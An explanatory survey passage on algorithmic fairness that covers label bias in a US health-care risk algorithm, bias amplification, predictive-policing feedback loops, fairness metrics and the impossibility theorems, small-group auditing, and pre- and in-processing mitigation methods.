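The share of selected patients who were Black was nearly twice as high with the model that predicted illness as with the one that predicted cost. The illness model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, which matters if the programme exists to save money.

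Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected from a lottery among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

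New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which owned the product, on 25 October 2019. They told it to show that the software, which Government Technology identified as Impact Pro, did not discriminate, or to stop using it. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). More than four years later, Ziad Obermeyer told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". In this testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), he did not name them. He proposed that public health programmes pay only for software whose developers state what it predicts and let others test it on independent data. (He had co-founded a company that offers such tests free of charge.)

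Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reanalysed the data that Obermeyer's team had released, which were synthetic to protect patients' privacy. They kept future cost as the label and changed the inputs. One model used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that describe current health, leaving out past spending, race, sex and age. However many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. This is because past spending partly measures access to care, so it helps to predict future cost but can mislead about illness. They also proved a general result, that an input does harm if, once the other inputs are known, it is associated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Whether to include race therefore depends on whether the bias is only in the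 inputs, as in the example of the teachers' letters, or in the label, as it is here.

A hospital may be able to check its label for bias before it builds a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that identified the least biased of the same three labels using 1,024 patients, or 3 percent of the available data.

### Cut-offs and exaggerated correlations

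The health-care software inherited a disparity in spending without making it much worse. To amplify a disparity takes a further step, and the simplest is a threshold. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with averages of 50 and 47 and the same standard deviation of 10 points. With a cut-off of 50, half of the first group and 38 percent of the second get through. With a cut-off of 70, the figures are 2.3 and 1.1 percent, so members of the first group are now about twice as likely to get through. But the gap has shrunk from 12 percentage points to about 1, so whether the stricter cut-off makes the disparity worse depends on whether one compares ratios or differences. The top of a ranking can also differ greatly between similar models. The retrained health-care models made highly correlated predictions, yet the Black share of the top 3 percent ranged from 14.1 to 26.7 percent.

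A model trained for accuracy may also exaggerate a pattern in its data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model on photographs labelled with the activity and the person doing it. Men were 33 percent of the cooks in the training pictures, but the model labelled only 16 percent of the cooks in new pictures as men. In a simplified example with 100 new pictures, the cook's sex might be obvious in half and unclear in the rest, with men making up 33 percent of the cooks in each half. Labelling every unclear cook a woman would be right for 67 percent of them. Labelling a random 67 percent of them women and the others men would match the training data but be right for only 56 percent. Training for accuracy therefore favours the first policy, which labels only 16 or 17 of the 100 cooks as men, although 33 are.

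Amplification averaged 5 percentage points across 212 activities, and 7.2 points across those that already leaned heavily towards one sex. For "serving", the male share fell from 40 percent in the training data to 12 percent in the model's labels. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, though. Zhao and colleagues then required the model's labels to stay close to the sex ratios in the training data, which removed 40.5 percent of the average amplification with almost no loss of accuracy. Because the method aims to match the training data, removing all of the amplification would still have left the original two-to-one imbalance among cooks.

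*BRIDGE the Gap* traces amplification in scoring to the direction of a model's errors. False positives raise a group's share of high scores, and false negatives lower it. Suppose a model wrongly gives a high score to 8 of every 100 native speakers and wrongly denies one to 5. Of every 100 English learners, it wrongly gives a high score to 3 and wrongly denies one to 10. The native speakers' share of high scores rises by 3 percentage points and the learners' share falls by 7, so the gap grows by 10.

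*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes the broader claim that most decision-making models will be more biased than their training data, because they maximise accuracy on a biased label and pick out traits that correlate with being Black. This is plausible for re-arrest, the paper's main example, but too strong as a general rule. The health-care software was also trained on a biased label, yet its cost predictions matched actual costs for patients of both races fairly closely.

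*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that studies of language models typically find stronger biases in the output than in the training data or the people who wrote it. Some biases are new, such as a preference for text written by language models over text written by people. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which five language models were told to favour one sex when predicting which students would pass a course. The instruction had more effect when it agreed with a pattern already in the data. For mathematics, where girls passed more often, an instruction to favour girls produced an average bias score of 0.246, against 0.095 for an instruction to favour boys. For Portuguese, where boys passed more often, the instruction to favour boys produced the higher score.

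### Feedback loops

A model can also amplify bias over time, when its decisions determine which data it receives next. For example, two districts might have equal crime, while past records show 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B, perhaps because police used to spend more time in A. Each week the police send out ten patrols, and each patrol finds one crime wherever it goes.

| | Patrols in proportion to records | All patrols to the district with more records |
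|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 : 40 (A has 60%) | 60 : 40 (A has 60%) |
| After 10 weeks | 120 : 80 (60%) | 160 : 40 (80%) |
| After 100 weeks | 660 : 440 (60%) | 1,060 : 40 (96%) |

In the first column, the error persists because A gets 60 percent of the patrols and so produces 60 percent of the new records. In the second column, nobody patrols B again, so the records eventually make it look as if nearly all crime happens in A.

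Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a version in which chance plays a part. Each day one officer goes to A or B with a probability equal to that district's share of the records. This works like drawing a coloured ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. If both districts have equal crime, A's long-run share of the records is a random draw from a beta distribution (here a bell-like curve) whose shape depends only on the starting records. Starting from 60 and 40, A's share will probably settle between 50 and 70 percent. Starting from 6 and 4, it could easily end up between 30 and 90 percent, because each early record changes the share more.

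If crime differs even slightly, proportional patrolling fails too. Let an officer find a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. When B gets a share *p* of the visits, its share of new records is

0.11*p* ÷ (0.11*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*))

When B's share of visits, *p*, is 50 percent, its share of new records is 52.4 percent. When *p* is 60 percent, B's share of new records is 62.3 percent. Its share of new records is always higher than its share of visits, so in the long run B gets every patrol.

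Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied PredPol's published crime-forecasting algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated actual drug use from a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's. By their estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland and was about equally common among racial groups. But two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have directed police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate for white residents, although it used only the type, place and time of past crimes. When they assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20 percent more crime, the forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the places the algorithm had already flagged.

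This was a simulation. Oakland had not used the algorithm to send out patrols, according to Lum's own summary, HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). Drug crime is also close to a worst case, because there is often no victim to call the police. Ensign and colleagues examined what happens when the records also include residents' reports. They compared the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime. Based on estimated drug use, the busier district should get 56.7 percent of patrols. Using only crimes that officers discovered, their model sent it 100 percent. With discovered and reported crimes weighted equally, their formula gives about 60 percent. The error is small in this case, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledged considerable evidence that they do not.

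They also proposed a correction. If one of two areas gets 90 percent of the patrols, the police should, before updating the model, discard 90 percent of the crimes that officers discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other area. In simulations this brought patrols back to roughly the right proportions. It needs no change to the software, but it would not correct for officers who record crime differently in different places.

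Lenders have no repayment records for the people they refuse, so the next round of training data doesn't show which refusals were mistakes. Hiring has a similar problem. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes a longer feedback loop, in which people adopt a model's biases and then write the text that trains its successor. It concludes that each generation of models will be more distorted than the last.

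### One model for everyone

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model. The bank in the invented loan example wrongly refused 120 of 800 good payers, or 15 percent. If three banks made errors at that rate independently, all three would refuse only about 3 of the 800. If they used the same model and threshold, all three would refuse the same 120 people. Real banks would fall in between, since they consult similar credit files even when their models differ. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) uses the term "outcome homogenisation" for cases where certain people get bad results from many systems at once.

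A shared model may also reduce the overall quality of decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that employers can collectively hire worse candidates with a common algorithm even if the algorithm is more accurate in each individual case. When employers judge candidates separately, one may hire a good candidate whom another overlooked.

Later models predict less harm. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* finds that results improve greatly when firms consider what their competitors will do instead of simply interviewing the top scorers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in the hiring market it models and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers a shared algorithm that combines the scores of many separate models, for instance by giving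 each candidate the highest score that any of them awards. In its simulations, this combined algorithm did best, separate models came close behind, and an ordinary shared model did worst. All these results come from theoretical markets and mostly concern total welfare, but a market could fill its jobs efficiently while every firm rejects the same few people.

### Human decisions as the alternative

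Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination by people is harder to prove than discrimination by a model. An employer accused of bias may lie about why one candidate seemed better than another, or may not know. Investigators can run a model again with one detail of an application changed, which they can't do with a hiring manager. They can also examine the model's training data and the outcome it was trained to predict. This lets them work out how much of a gap between groups comes from the choice of outcome, the inputs or the model, and how much comes from earlier disadvantages, such as poor schools.

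The health-care study supports this argument. The researchers traced the disparity to a single choice of label, and changing the label removed most of it. Doctors could overrule the software, but doing so had barely changed the result.

Lum and Isaac argue the opposite about policing. They say people can expect a police chief to justify where officers go, but software that few understand can make the same biased strategy seem scientific and neutral. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that models don't automatically improve matters. They want the law to require developers to keep every component of a model, including its training data, and make it available for examination. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

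## How is fairness measured, and why can the measures not all hold at once?

A fairness metric is a formula that compares a model's decisions or errors across groups or individuals. Most common metrics use the four counts in the loan example (true and false positives, true and false negatives), but some compare everyone in each group, some only the people who would repay, and others only the people the model flags. If the groups have different base rates, a model that looks equal on some of these comparisons will look unequal on others.

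In the formulas below, *A* is a person's group, *R* is the risk score, *Y* = 1 means the outcome being predicted occurs, and *Ŷ* = 1 means the model flags the person. The vertical bar means "given", so P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = a) is the share of group a that the model flags.

### Equal shares

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = a) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = b)

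The moral idea is that belonging to a group should not affect a person's chance of getting a benefit or a burden. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considered this suitable for jobs and university places, where proportional numbers may be a legal or institutional goal, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

The 80 percent test for employers, also called the four-fifths rule, is a looser version. If *s* is a group's selection rate and *s*(max) is the rate of the most successful group, the test is

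*s* ÷ *s*(max) < 0.8

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), regulators "generally" treat a ratio of selection rates below 80 percent as a sign of adverse impact, so exceptions are possible. The result also depends on whether one compares hiring rates or rejection rates. An employer that hires 95 percent of one group and 80 percent of another passes with a ratio of 84 percent, although it rejects the second group four times as often. An employer that hires 5 percent and 3 percent fails with a ratio of 60 percent, even though its rejection rates of 95 and 97 percent are nearly equal.

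Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made two objections to demographic parity. The first, which Dwork and colleagues had already raised, is that a firm can satisfy it by accepting the right share of a group but the wrong people. Hardt and colleagues added that this can happen by accident if a lender has little data on the group. The second is that demographic parity can rule out a perfect prediction. If 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of another would repay, a lender who lent to exactly the people who would repay would violate demographic parity.

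### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = y, *A* = a) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = y, *A* = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

This means equal false positive rates when y = 0 and equal false negative rates when y = 1. Equal opportunity is weaker because it requires the same chance in every group only for people with the good outcome, who in lending are those who would repay. If "positive" means a predicted default, as in the loan example, equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues count repayment as the positive outcome, so they state the same requirement as equal true positive rates.

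Equalized odds reflects the moral idea that people who would behave in the same way should have the same chances, whatever other members of their group do. A perfect prediction always satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues also wanted to change incentives. A lender that predicts poorly for a minority usually loses little, while the minority's good payers are harmed. Equalized odds shifts more of the loss to the lender, which gives it a reason to collect better data.

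These measures rely on the labels being correct, so they cannot detect label bias. Hardt and colleagues also proved that two situations can produce identical statistics on group, outcome and prediction for different reasons, one of which seems fair and the other unfair. Any measure that uses only those three variables will give the same result for both.

### Scores that mean the same thing

Predictive parity starts from the people the model flags and asks how many of them turn out to have the outcome. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it must be equal across groups:

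P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A* = a) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A* = b)

Calibration requires the same of every score *r*, and not just of the flagged people as a whole:

P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = r, *A* = a) = P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = r, *A* = b)

Both rest on the moral idea that a prediction should be equally good evidence about everyone. If a score of 7 meant a 60 percent risk for men and a 40 percent risk for women, a judge would have a reason to treat a man differently from a woman with the same score.

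A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because the scores above the threshold may be distributed differently in each group. Suppose the bank flags everyone with a risk above 50 percent, and this flags 100 people in each group. In the first group, 80 of them have a risk of 90 percent and 20 have a risk of 60 percent, so 84 will default. In the second group, 20 have a risk of 90 percent and 80 have a risk of 60 percent, so 66 will default. A given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, but flagged people in the first group are more likely to default than those in the second.

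### Similar people and counterfactual people

The measures so far concern averages, and an average can hide unfair treatment of individuals. Individual fairness, the proposal by Dwork and colleagues that a system should treat similar people similarly, is a condition on every pair of people:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

*D* is the distance between the two people's sets of outcome probabilities, *M*(*x*) and *M*(*y*), and *d* is the distance between the people themselves. A lender could pass by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, but that would be useless, so Dwork and colleagues look for the system that costs the lender least among those that pass. They also proved that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only when the two groups are alike, meaning that one could pair their members with little distance between partners. When the groups differ, treating similar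 people similarly can leave a gap between the groups' overall outcome rates.

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with herself. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, called a prediction fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group:

P(*Ŷ*(*A*←a) = y | *X* = x, *A* = a) = P(*Ŷ*(*A*←b) = y | *X* = x, *A* = a)

*X* stands for the person's other recorded traits. The left side is the prediction for her as she is, and the right side is the prediction if her group had been b and everything that depends on her group had changed with it. Calculating the right side requires a causal model, a set of equations describing which traits influence which others. The analyst uses the person's record to estimate the background factors that her group did not influence, changes her group in the equations, and recalculates the prediction.

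Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. With invented numbers, a driver's liking for red might equal his aggressiveness, plus 2 points if he belongs to that race. Two drivers with an aggressiveness of 5, only one of whom belongs to that race, would score 5 and 7, and an insurer that goes by colour alone would charge the second more. An insurer that knows each driver's race can subtract the 2 points and charge both the same. As with the teachers' letters, a model needs the protected attribute to remove the bias.

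The moral idea is that nobody should do worse because of a trait they didn't choose, including through its effects on their job or address. Applying this idea requires a causal model that the data can rarely confirm. Two analysts who disagree about whether and how race affects income can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same lender is fair.

### The arithmetic of the conflict

Chouldechova showed why predictive parity and equal error rates conflict. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The number who have the outcome is *pN*, and the model misses a share of them equal to the false negative rate (FNR), so the number of true positives is

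TP = *pN* × (1 − FNR)

PPV is the true positives divided by everyone flagged, TP ÷ (TP + FP). Solving this for the false positives gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

The false positive rate (FPR) is FP divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't have the outcome. Putting the three together, *N* cancels:

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This holds for any model because it follows from the definitions. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first bracket differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The exception is a model that produces no false positives, since a PPV of 100 percent makes the second bracket zero.

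Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and in both groups the PPV is 80 percent and the FNR is 20 percent.

| | Group 1 (base rate 50%) | Group 2 (base rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |
| PPV | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
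| FNR | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% |
| **FPR** | **100 ÷ 500 = 20%** | **40 ÷ 800 = 5%** |

A person without the outcome is four times as likely to be a false positive in group 1 as in group 2. Lowering group 1's false positive rate to 5 percent would change its PPV or its FNR. If the PPV stays at 80 percent, the FNR must rise to 80 percent, so the model would miss 400 of the 500 people with the outcome. If the FNR stays at 20 percent, the PPV must rise to 94 percent. That requires a much more accurate model for group 1, and predictive parity would still fail.

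Chouldechova connected the gap in false positive rates to punishment. If courts give flagged defendants 12 months and everyone else 6, people who would not have reoffended serve 7.2 months on average in group 1 and 6.3 in group 2. The difference is the 6 extra months multiplied by the 15-point gap. The same conflict between measures lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, whose critics cited its unequal error rates while its makers cited its predictive parity.

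Predictive parity can also fail when error rates are equal. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) described a hypothetical parole model with false positive and false negative rates of 40 percent for both sexes. In their example, half of the women and two-thirds of the men fail on parole. When the model predicts failure, it is wrong 40 percent of the time for women and 25 percent for men. When it predicts success, it is wrong 40 percent of the time for women and 57 percent for men.

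### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result is about yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar one for scores. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30 percent have the outcome, and so on for every score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
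- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The theorem states that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. Darlington found the same two exceptions in 1971 for Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions of a fair test.

The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, all the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the outcome. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. The balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. With the numbers from the table:

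Group 1: 500*x* + 500*y* = 500

Group 2: 800*x* + 200*y* = 200

The first equation gives *x* + *y* = 1 and the second gives 4*x* + *y* = 1, so *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Everyone without the outcome must score 0 and everyone with it must score 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and many values of *x* and *y* satisfy them, so an imperfect score can meet all three conditions, though it won't necessarily do so. For instance, a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three, but a judge couldn't use it to tell who is riskier.

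The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so a parole board that estimates risk by intuition faces the same conflict as one that uses a computer. Demographic parity, which requires equal average scores across groups, also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, because a calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate.

### Is each measure really a requirement of fairness?

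Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness, so their conflict with other measures poses no dilemma. He imagines a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers don't know people's heights, but they know their stride lengths, which predict height equally well for men and women. They exclude everyone with a stride of 160 or more. This wrongly excludes 20 of the 100 women who are short enough to go and 40 of the 80 men who are, giving false positive rates of 20 and 50 percent. The men's rate is higher because more men than women have long strides and fewer are short enough for the trip, not because anyone overestimated the men's heights.

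To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men with the same stride, who are just as likely to be too tall. Long thinks this would be less fair. He also considers a government that gives cash to people at high risk of re-arrest. Black defendants in the COMPAS data have a higher base rate, so equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for them, making the money harder for them to get. He concludes that a fair procedure needs a threshold that gives proper weight to the interests of the people affected, and that with such a threshold the scores must be calibrated. He does not conclude that COMPAS is fair, partly because its label is re-arrest and not crime.

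The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that fairness might require. In his example, there are 20 people in each of two rooms, and each person holds a coin with a known bias. In the first room, ten coins have a 90 percent chance of heads and ten have a 10 percent chance. In the second room, the chances are 60 and 40 percent. The best anyone can do is predict heads for each coin whose chance of heads is above 50 percent. On average, this gives false positive and false negative rates of 10 percent in the first room and 40 percent in the second, and positive predictive values of 90 and 60 percent. The base rate is 50 percent in both rooms, and the prediction ignores which room a person is in, so it is hard to see what could be unfair about it.

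In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's bias is a fact about that coin, while a borrower's risk score comes from the records of other people who resemble her. She can object to being judged by what they did, but the person with the coin has no such complaint. This weakens the inference from coins to credit scores, but it does not show that the borrower is owed equal error rates.

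Calibration also has critics. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, define unfairness as a form of wrongful discrimination, which normally means that a practice leaves one group worse off than another. In the first of their two cases, Ann and Bob use a film recommender that shows each of them their chance of enjoying a film. A good film is worth +1 and a bad one −1, so it makes sense to watch anything above 50 percent. The scores are accurate for women but not for men. If the recommender shows Bob 60 percent for a film but his real chance is 40 percent, he watches it and loses 0.2 on average. Men as a group end up worse off, so the lack of calibration is unfair.

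In the second case, a judge sorts prisoners into high and low risk and denies parole to the high-risk ones. The cut-offs differ for men and women to equalise the error rates, so the "high risk" label means something different for each sex. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each prisoner who would not have reoffended but stays in prison. The average harm to such prisoners is the same for men and women, so neither sex is worse off and the miscalibration is not discrimination.

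The second case depends on how they count harm. They leave out prisoners who would have reoffended, and acknowledge that equal error rates no longer guarantee equal harm if the average covers all prisoners. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen, whose definition of discrimination they use, also doubts that calibration is required. He points out that people do not usually call a hiring process unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and sees no obvious reason to judge algorithms differently.

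Long would object to the judge's separate cut-offs for men and women, since a man and a woman with the same risk can get different decisions. Loi and Heitz would answer that with a single cut-off, harmless prisoners of one sex are more likely than those of the other to stay in prison. Long judges a decision by what the decision-maker could know at the time, so two people with equal risk have equal claims. Defenders of equal error rates look at what people went on to do, and give equal claims to all those who would have stayed out of trouble. No procedure can fully respect both kinds of claim when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

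### Ways around the theorems

Other researchers accept both measures and study which combinations can hold together. The theorems rule out some combinations, but many smaller ones remain possible. Defrance and De Bie (2023) checked seven common measures for yes-or-no predictions, including demographic parity, predictive parity and equality of each error rate. They found that every pair can hold together across a range of base rates. They also found 12 combinations to which no other measure can be added, seven with two measures and five with three. A designer can therefore satisfy two or three of the seven measures, but must choose which to give up.

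Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates. A single cut-off for everyone can then meet both conditions, as the two groups from the table show. In group 1, the lender keeps its decisions and gives each flagged person a score of 80 percent and everyone else 20 percent. In group 2, it clears a random 4 percent of the people it would have flagged and flags a random 16 percent of the rest. It now flags 320 people, of whom 160 have the outcome, so their score is 50 percent. The other 680 get a score of 6 percent. With a cut-off of 40 percent, both groups have false positive and false negative rates of 20 percent, and every score matches the observed frequency.

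In this crude version, the number of people in group 2 who are wrongly flagged rises from 40 to 160, and the lender catches no more defaulters than before. Flagged people now have an 80 percent risk of default in group 1 and a 50 percent risk in group 2, so predictive parity no longer holds. Reich and Vijaykumar's own method searches for the solution that loses the least accuracy, but it also has to randomise some scores, and they acknowledge that predictive values will differ. Whether a solution exists depends on the cut-off, the base rates and how informative the inputs are.

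They applied the method to COMPAS scores and removed the gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also simulated a lender with survey data on whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills, and required only equal opportunity between people with more and less education. The share of good payers who got a loan rose from 66.1 to 72.7 percent in the less educated group and fell from 79.5 to 72.7 percent in the more educated group. The lender's loss, a weighted count of its errors, rose by about 3 percent. When the lender instead left out sensitive inputs, the shares fell to 51.8 and 60.3 percent, and its loss rose by 14 percent.

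Another option is to accept rates that are close without being equal. Suppose a regulator tolerates gaps of up to five percentage points. With the same base rates of 50 and 20 percent, a somewhat more accurate model could pass:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 375 ÷ 417 = 89.9% | 160 ÷ 188 = 85.1% | 4.8 |
| FNR | 125 ÷ 500 = 25.0% | 40 ÷ 200 = 20.0% | 5.0 |
| FPR | 42 ÷ 500 = 8.4% | 28 ÷ 800 = 3.5% | 4.9 |

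Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximate fairness requires approximately perfect prediction or approximately equal base rates. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the model must approach one of these two exceptions, but this leaves room for tolerances that a regulator might find acceptable. Whether two groups' rates count as close depends on how the regulator compares them. In this example, people without the outcome are still 2.4 times as likely to be flagged in group 1 as in group 2, so a regulator who compared ratios would reject the model.

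Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker criterion than calibration, which they call Spanning. It follows from calibration and keeps some of its properties but, unlike calibration, is compatible with equalized odds in nontrivial cases. In such cases, a score that meets both Spanning and equalized odds is not guaranteed to match the observed frequency in each group.

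Kusner and colleagues argue that base rates differ because group membership itself affects the outcome, for instance when prejudiced employers refuse to hire people who then default on their loans. A fair lender, in their view, should therefore predict only the part of the outcome that race does not cause. This part is by construction unrelated to race, so the conflict between the measures disappears. But the lender will then underestimate how often some applicants default, and somebody has to cover the losses. This approach, called counterfactual fairness, also tends to produce equal approval rates, and one paper has argued that it is "basically demographic parity". *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this. Parity clearly does not guarantee counterfactual fairness, since a lender can equalize approval rates by picking borrowers arbitrarily,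 without treating anyone as it would have treated her in another group.

### Small groups and chance

All of these results concern true rates, but an auditor has only estimates from a limited number of people. Hardt and colleagues assumed that the rates were known, which is reasonable for two large groups but less so when auditors divide people into smaller ones, as they often have good reason to do. Suppose an employer hires 40 percent of Black men, 20 percent of Black women, 20 percent of white men and 40 percent of white women, with equal numbers of applicants in each group. The rate is 30 percent for each race and each sex, so the employer satisfies demographic parity on both counts while hiring Black women at half the rate of white women.

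Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, so 2,000 applicants would average 50 per subgroup. With groups this small, chance alone produces large gaps. If an employer gives everyone the same 30 percent chance of a job and a subgroup has 20 applicants, there is about a 24 percent probability that the employer will hire four or fewer of them and appear to fail the four-fifths rule. The rule can also miss real gaps. With 10,000 applicants in each of two groups, hiring rates of 30 and 25 percent are very unlikely to differ by chance, but the employer passes because the ratio between them is 83 percent, above the 80 percent threshold.

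Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, reports both kinds of mistake in standard audits and proposes replacing fixed cut-offs with hypothesis tests suited to the size of the group. For large groups the thesis uses a Wald test, which divides the observed gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance:

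*z* = (rate of group 1 − rate of group 2) ÷ standard error

A *z* value beyond about 2 in either direction would be rare if the true rates were equal. In the example with 10,000 applicants per group, *z* is about 8. The test relies on an approximation that is unreliable for small groups, so Ferrara uses Bayesian inference for them, which gives a range of plausible rates instead of a single estimate. If an employer hires 4 of 20 applicants, and every hiring rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the true rate is probably between 8 and 42 percent.

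An auditor can't tell from so wide a range whether the employer discriminates. Ferrara calls this a "no-power zone", where there is too little data to reject the hypothesis that the system is fair. With 50 people in each group and rates of around 30 percent, a conventional test detects only gaps of about 18 percentage points or more. With 5,000 in each group, it can detect a gap of about 2 points. An employer that attracts very few applicants from a minority could therefore pass such a test year after year, so an auditor should report the smallest gap the test could have found with the result. Testing 40 subgroups creates the opposite risk, that of false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent chance of one, an auditor should expect about two even when the employer is perfectly fair.

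## How is a fairness measure built into a model, and what does it cost?

A developer who has chosen a fairness measure can enforce it at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes how the model learns from that data, and post-processing keeps the model but changes the decisions based on its scores. All three can reduce accuracy. The loss was small in most tests on real data, but it depends on the measure and on how strictly the developer applies it.

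### Reweighing the training data

Deleting the protected attribute often does little to make a model fairer. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained a decision tree on US census data to predict who had a high income. The tree predicted a high income more often for men than for women, and the gap was 16.5 percentage points with sex as an input and 16.7 without it.

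One of their remedies, reweighing, makes some records count for more than others in training:

weight = share of records expected if group and outcome were unrelated ÷ share observed

Suppose a lender approved 300 of 500 past applicants in group A and 100 of 500 in group B. It approved 40 percent overall, so if approval were unrelated to group, each group would have 200 approvals and 300 refusals.

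| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 300 | 200 | 0.67 |
| A, refused | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
| B, approved | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |
| B, refused | 400 | 300 | 0.75 |

The learning algorithm now counts each approved member of B as two people, and both groups have a weighted approval rate of 40 percent. Kamiran and Calders also tried changing the labels, a method they called massaging. In this example, massaging would mark 100 refused members of B as approved and 100 approved members of A as refused, starting with the borderline cases. Reweighing is less intrusive because it leaves every label unchanged.

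A model trained on balanced data can still make unbalanced decisions, because it can learn from inputs that differ between the groups. A related technique, which duplicates some borderline records and drops others, cut the gap between groups on the census data to 3.3 points, while the decision tree's accuracy fell from 86.05 to 84.3 percent.

### Changing the weights during training

Reweighing sets the weights once, before anyone has seen what the model does. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, reset them repeatedly. Their program looks for a model that minimises

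error + λ × (gap between groups − permitted gap)

The number λ is the penalty for unfairness. An ordinary learning algorithm trains a model, and the program measures the gap in the model's decisions. If the gap is too large, the program raises λ, converts the new value into weights on the training examples, and trains again. It stops when changing either the model or λ would make little difference to the result.

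Suppose the groups are equal in size and the first model approves too many members of A. The program might add 0.2 to the penalty for approving anyone in A and subtract 0.2 for anyone in B. Wrongly rejecting a good payer then counts 0.8 in A and 1.2 in B, while wrongly approving a defaulter counts 1.2 in A and 0.8 in B. The next model will therefore tend to approve fewer people in A and more in B.

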